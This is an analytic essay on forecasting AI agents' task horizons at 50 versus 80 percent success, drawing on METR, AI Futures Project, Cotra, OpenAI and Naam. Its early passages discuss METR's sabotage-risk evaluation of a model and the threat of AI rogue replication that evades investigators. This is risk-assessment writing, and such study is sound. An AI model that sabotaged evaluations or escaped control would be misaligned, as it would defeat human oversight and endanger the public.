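The 50 percent horizon is a cautious choice here because models reach a given task length at 50 percent success before they reach it at higher rates. But much of METR's reasoning about safety depends on models being unreliable. METR expects the 80 percent horizon to be about four times shorter, or five hours if the 50 percent horizon is 20, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR argues that a tenfold speed-up needs almost full automation with very little oversight, because engineers who had to review and correct the code would probably spend more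 than a tenth of their former working time doing so. Rogue replication would need even more reliability, since the AI system would have to evade police and fraud investigators.

METR used an 80 percent horizon to assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have sabotaged the evaluation. It thought the model's 80 percent horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours, and took this as a sign that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage.

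This reasoning is weaker for dangers that remain even when the agent fails often. On a curve with METR's average slope, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 20 hours completes a fifth of 100-hour tasks. That could be enough for an actor who can check results and try many different projects.

METR's task suite could barely test for a 20-hour horizon. To see how high a score was possible, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its 50 percent horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR got direct evidence from two software projects that it estimated would each take a person more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each project, counting attempts by an early version of the model.

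The 50 percent horizon of frontier models probably passed 20 hours within months of METR's November 2025 argument. A model released in April 2026 had horizons of 17.4 hours at 50 percent and 3.1 hours at 80 percent, according to values Malo and colleagues took from METR's data file. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 50 percent horizon would have reached 20 hours in early May 2026, and the 80 percent horizon would reach it in late March 2027. Once the 50 percent horizon had passed 20 hours, METR's argument no longer ruled out the two dangers, though that doesn't show that either had become possible.

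### The automated coder, at 80 percent

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses an 80 percent success threshold. Its main milestone for programming is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's original model, this happened when AI systems reached an 80 percent horizon of a length that each forecaster chose separately.

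In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, executive director Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

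Cutting the task length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. Keeping the one-year length but requiring only 50 percent success would bring the date forward by another nine months, to about autumn 2027. The choice of success rate therefore shifts the date more than the cut in task length does, although the update discusses only the cut.

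The task length and the success rate also can't be judged separately. On a curve with METR's average slope, an agent that completes 80 percent of year-long tasks also completes half of five-year tasks and 90 percent of tasks lasting four or five months, so any of these three requirements would give the same date. The requirement of 80 percent success on year-long tasks is better understood as an allowance for what METR's tasks leave out, such as vague instructions and unfamiliar code, since nobody expects a company to assign its engineers isolated five-year tasks.

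Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, which is 10.7 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At a steady four months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The model reaches the milestone earlier because it allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially and AI systems to speed up AI research. According to the January note, the model is highly sensitive to one setting, which controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling is. Changing it can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

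### Replacing the horizon with other measures

By August the forecasters trusted the horizon less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If the automated coder needed an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, the date would be three or four months later.

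This calculation accounts for reliability without a success-rate threshold, because failed attempts take up engineers' time and so reduce uplift. But uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, while Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 in an internal survey.

The forecasts for the automated coder combined uplift, company revenue and the horizon. They assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible.

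| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because each method needs a guess about the level that corresponds to an automated coder. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

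The November update moved the dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

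The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such automated researchers would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running their existing model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. None of the methods in their summary directly uses a task horizon at a stated success rate.

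Lowering the success threshold would not produce these dates either. If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 110 days, it reaches a working year at the end of May 2028, and the 80 percent horizon reaches it in February 2029. If a superhuman researcher needs horizons that long, the 2027 forecast depends on progress speeding up.

The evidence for that speed-up is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered that evidence proprietary. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was difficult to tell exactly how much.

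In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the original scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to 75 percent. The November estimate covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, where reality is five months ahead of the scenario.

### Cotra's forecast at 50 percent

In January, Cotra forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case recent growth was faster. Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

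Claude Opus 4.6 prompted the change. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The share of these tasks it could do was therefore about three quarters if any success counted, but about a fifth if the work had to be dependable.

The trend passed 24 hours at 50 percent success in about June 2026, half a year earlier than the January forecast. If the forecast had been for 24 hours at 80 percent, it would have been too bold instead of too cautious, because the same trend would reach that level only around March 2027. The revised figure may be slightly high, since doubling every 110 days from 40 hours in September gives about 78 hours at the end of December.

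Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks mean much, because people can usually split longer projects into parts and work on them in parallel. Few tasks inherently take a year the way fixing one bug inherently takes an hour. In the extreme case, agents that could "consistently" do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

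If it did work, the required length would fall from a year to two working weeks, or 80 hours. But "consistently" implies a success rate well above 50 percent. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, agents would reach 80 hours at 50 percent success in early January 2027 and at 80 percent success in September 2027. They would reach it in about February 2028 at 90 percent success, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "consistently".

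### When two forecasts use different rates

The fast curve in *AI 2027* had a horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and in January Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026. Growing from 4 to 24 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or one every four and a half months, so Cotra seems to start from the scenario's level and expect a normal year of growth.

The four-hour figure is for an 80 percent success rate, while Cotra's 24-hour figure is for 50 percent. Cotra's figure corresponds to 4.8 hours at 80 percent, which the curve would have passed within weeks of the end of 2025. Cotra therefore expected progress to be about 11 months behind the curve.

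The same mistake would have made GPT-5 look on schedule in August 2025, because its 50 percent horizon was less than one doubling short of four hours with almost five months left in the year. Its 80 percent horizon, which tdo correctly used, was more than three doublings short. One of the scenario's forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their original model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original.

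The next table lists the published lengths at both success rates. The last row gives measured values, and every other row uses the ratio of five to estimate the length at the rate its source did not use.

| Forecast or evaluation | Rate used | Length at 50 percent | Length at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, month-long tasks | 50% | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| METR, level still judged safe | 50% | 20 hours | 4 hours |
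| *AI 2027* fast curve, end of 2025 | 80% | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Cotra in January, end of 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Cotra in March, end of 2026 | 50% | over 100 hours | over 20 hours |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder, before April 2026 | 80% | 15 years | 3 years |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder, from April 2026 | 80% | 5 years | 1 year |
| Best model of April 2026, measured | both | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

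METR's safe level and the scenario's level for the end of 2025 are both four hours at 80 percent success, although one of the sources gives its figure as 20 hours. Kokotajlo's working year of 2,000 hours, also at 80 percent, is 500 times as long, or about nine doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take three years. METR did not say in that evaluation where between the two levels its concern would begin.

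## Do the two thresholds behave the same way on real work?

The forecasts and evaluations so far take their success rates from benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic grader. A scenario step would be real work, often with vague instructions and no grader. Since September 2026, AI companies have published some evidence on real work. They sort the tasks their own researchers give to agents by how long they would take a human, and report how often the agents succeed.

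### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers January to July. The tasks are whatever researchers ask coding agents to do in their ordinary work. "Researchers" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

The task length is an estimate of how long a person would need, not a measured time. OpenAI does not say in the September report who or what made the estimates. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model made such estimates in OpenAI's June study of people who use its coding agent, Codex.

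OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026) explains that these rates count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. In September, OpenAI also counted successes that needed help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the rates in the two reports don't form one series.

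Counting only unaided successes lowers the success rate substantially. If more than half of the successes in March needed help, the 13 percent unaided rate would correspond to an overall rate of more than 26 percent. The two rates would differ by at least 0.85 log-odds, more than half the distance from 50 to 80 percent success.

Anthropic's published measure estimates the share of research and development work that Claude leads, which was 26 percent in August. It does not give a success rate for tasks of a given length, so it has no 50 or 80 percent horizon to compare.

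### Two length bands and two dates

The two bands are one doubling apart in task length, so the difference between their log-odds is an estimate of the slope.

| | March | October | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% (log-odds −1.21) | 46% (−0.16) | 0.15 |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% (−1.90) | 35% (−0.62) | 0.18 |
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
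| Horizon ratio | 4 | 8 | |

In October the slope was 0.46, which makes the 50 percent horizon about eight times as long as the 80 percent horizon. At METR's average slope of 0.6, it is five times as long.

The delay formula depends only on how fast agents gain log-odds on tasks of a fixed length. On the shorter band they gained 0.15 a month, so going from 50 to 80 percent would take a little over nine months if that speed continued. On the longer band it would take seven and a half. The worked example based on METR's trend assumed 0.17 a month, which gave a little over eight months. The delay is similar even though agents are far less capable on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's.

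That agreement rests on four numbers. With only two bands, a logistic curve fits exactly, so the data can't show whether it is the right shape. Neither band has come near 80 percent success, and the slope is sensitive to small errors. Rounding to whole percentages alone allows an October ratio anywhere from 7 to 10. Errors in the estimated task lengths would also put some tasks in the wrong band and make the slope look flatter than it is.

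The mix of tasks changed too. According to The Rundown AI, better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise in success. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, the figures overstate the agents' progress. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If tasks of a given length became harder, the figures understate the agents' progress.

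A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem. In August 2025, METR (2025) tested agents on 18 issues from two open-source projects and evaluated their solutions with automatic tests and manual review. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Eighteen tasks are too few to locate an 80 percent horizon, but repeating a larger set with each new model would separate improvements in the agents from improvements in how people delegate to them.

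### Some kinds of work are a year ahead of others

OpenAI also breaks success down by kind of task. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from press accounts of the November report. Two of the press figures come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those for the three broader categories, which cover August to October, come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last column assumes that the log-odds of success rise by 0.15 a month for every kind of task.

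| Kind of task | Success rate | Months until 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | less than 1 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 3 |
| Communication | 69% | 4 |
| Analysis | 58% | 7 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 11 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 13 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 15 |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | 17 |

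The kinds of work are up to 16 months apart, almost twice the delay between the 50 and 80 percent thresholds. Some of that spread may come from task length, since watching a training run could be a shorter task than writing serving code. Even so, a forecaster learns more from knowing what a step involves than from an average over all research work.

Selection makes all these rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research. Researchers presumably avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, and OpenAI excludes outcomes it can't judge. TechRadar notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the reported rates are too high, though the effect shrinks as success rises because there are fewer failures to miss. If it wrongly passed one failure in ten, a true rate of 50 percent would appear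 as 55, a gain of 0.2 log-odds, and a true rate of 78 percent would appear as about 80, a gain of 0.13. At 0.15 log-odds a month, agents would seem to reach 80 percent about a month early.

### Naam's critique, and Google's chart

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast success is rising. In November 2026, the writer and investor Ramez Naam used Google's and OpenAI's data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark charts are badly misleading about current AI capabilities and their growth. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

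Naam's OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools can malfunction. A straight line through OpenAI's two October bands also reaches 80 percent at about 16 minutes, with no adjustment. Naam's figure would be shorter without the adjustment, so agents probably do worse on short tasks than the line through the longer ones predicts.

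For comparison, Naam estimates horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. This method gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. He finds that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than a hundred times too high.

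Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's baseliners are new to each task, and Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same changes. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, the same task would be several times shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold and argues that it is too small to explain the gap.

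The gap between real work and METR's tasks is smaller at 50 percent success than at 80 percent. The October line gives a real-work horizon of about 2.2 hours, while press accounts imply 40 hours for the best models on METR's tasks. That is a factor of 18, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for contractors and maintainers. Measuring human time differently would lengthen the 50 and 80 percent horizons by the same factor, so it can't explain why the gap is almost twice as wide at 80 percent. The difference comes from the flatter slope on real work.

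### A hundredfold gap is seven doublings

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over two years, and his 33-fold gap takes 20 months. A constant gap between benchmark and real work therefore causes a constant delay, as does a constant ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

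Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. He says the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* curve or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The published bands also suggest a widening gap. If the March and October lines are extended down to shorter tasks, the 50 percent horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months. The index would have predicted a doubling time of about four months over the same period.

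The same four success rates therefore support two forecasts more than five years apart. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks keeps gaining 0.18 log-odds a month, it reaches 80 percent in about September 2027. If the 80 percent horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it reaches the middle of that band, 5.7 hours, in 2033.

Neither trend can continue for long. Agents are improving faster on the longer band than on the shorter one, and if both rates continued, the longer tasks would become the easier ones by the end of 2027. The slow forecast is also weaker because it depends on horizons of 13 and 16 minutes, more than three doublings below the middle of the shorter band. Rounding and changes in what researchers delegate strongly affect those values. Naam's comparison gives the slow forecast some support, since he finds slow growth at the 80 percent threshold in the companies' own data.

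If Naam is correct, the slow forecast is right that progress may be harder near 80 percent than near 50. On the extended lines, success on 15-minute tasks rose only from 77 to 81 percent in seven months, or 0.03 log-odds a month. If success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 0.15 log-odds a month until it reached 70 percent and then slowed to the 15-minute rate, the delay from 50 to 80 percent would be 22 months instead of nine.

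The kind of failure that Naam adjusts for could cause such a slowdown. Better models can't complete an unsolvable task, though they might ask about an ambiguous one. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, the success rate can't exceed 90 percent, and OpenAI's figures for the shorter band would imply a delay of almost 12 months, compared with a little under nine on the solvable tasks alone.

### Replies

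METR and the AI Futures Project do not seem to have answered Naam publicly in the days after his post. Richard Hanania accepted Naam's argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* and used it against a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend to very short timelines.

Naam acknowledges that METR understands its tasks take an expert less time than a newcomer, and that the *AI 2027* forecasters said benchmark and real-world times could differ a lot. The AI Futures Project's year-long requirement leaves a wide margin for that difference, and its newer forecasts rely more on coding uplift. An 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes on real work doesn't contradict a forecast based on uplift, because researchers can gain a lot from agents that often fail.

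But the same forecasters rely on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing, and outsiders can't check the redacted data behind it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other added resources probably account for much of this speed-up, though they don't settle how much AI itself contributed. Mother Jones reports that Cotra agreed the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

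In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written before Naam's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. His reasons concern the general pace of progress, so they don't show whether the task horizon at 80 percent success is growing slowly on real work.

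### How far the benchmark delay carries over

A forecaster first has to check whose working time a scenario step's length refers to. METR's trend is the right one to read if the step is measured in the time of someone new to the problem, but the same number of hours describes a much harder task if they are the hours of an expert who knows the systems involved. At four months per doubling, the factors of 18 and 33 between benchmark and real work shift the 50 percent date by 17 months and the 80 percent date by 20. Using the wrong person's working time therefore shifts the date about twice as far as using the wrong threshold.

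The delay between the two thresholds applies best to steps that resemble benchmark tasks, with a clear goal, working tools and a result that someone can check. For those steps, the eight months from METR's trend agrees with the seven and a half to nine months from OpenAI's bands. For work in which some failures have nothing to do with ability, eight or nine months is better read as a minimum, and Naam's evidence makes a delay of a year or two plausible.

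METR's tasks leave out much of what produces such failures. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, which include automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, few limits on resources and few punishments for mistakes. A covert or irreversible step would differ from METR's tasks in most of these ways, and so would many of the steps that need high reliability.

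For open-ended research, even the 50 percent date is unclear. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both results, though the sample was small and they knew that an AI had written the agents' papers. The agents had found many of the same problems in their own reviews but mostly responded by adding caveats. They also stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent. Extra attempts would help less here than the retry formulas suggest, because these agents had time and money left to try again and didn't use them well.
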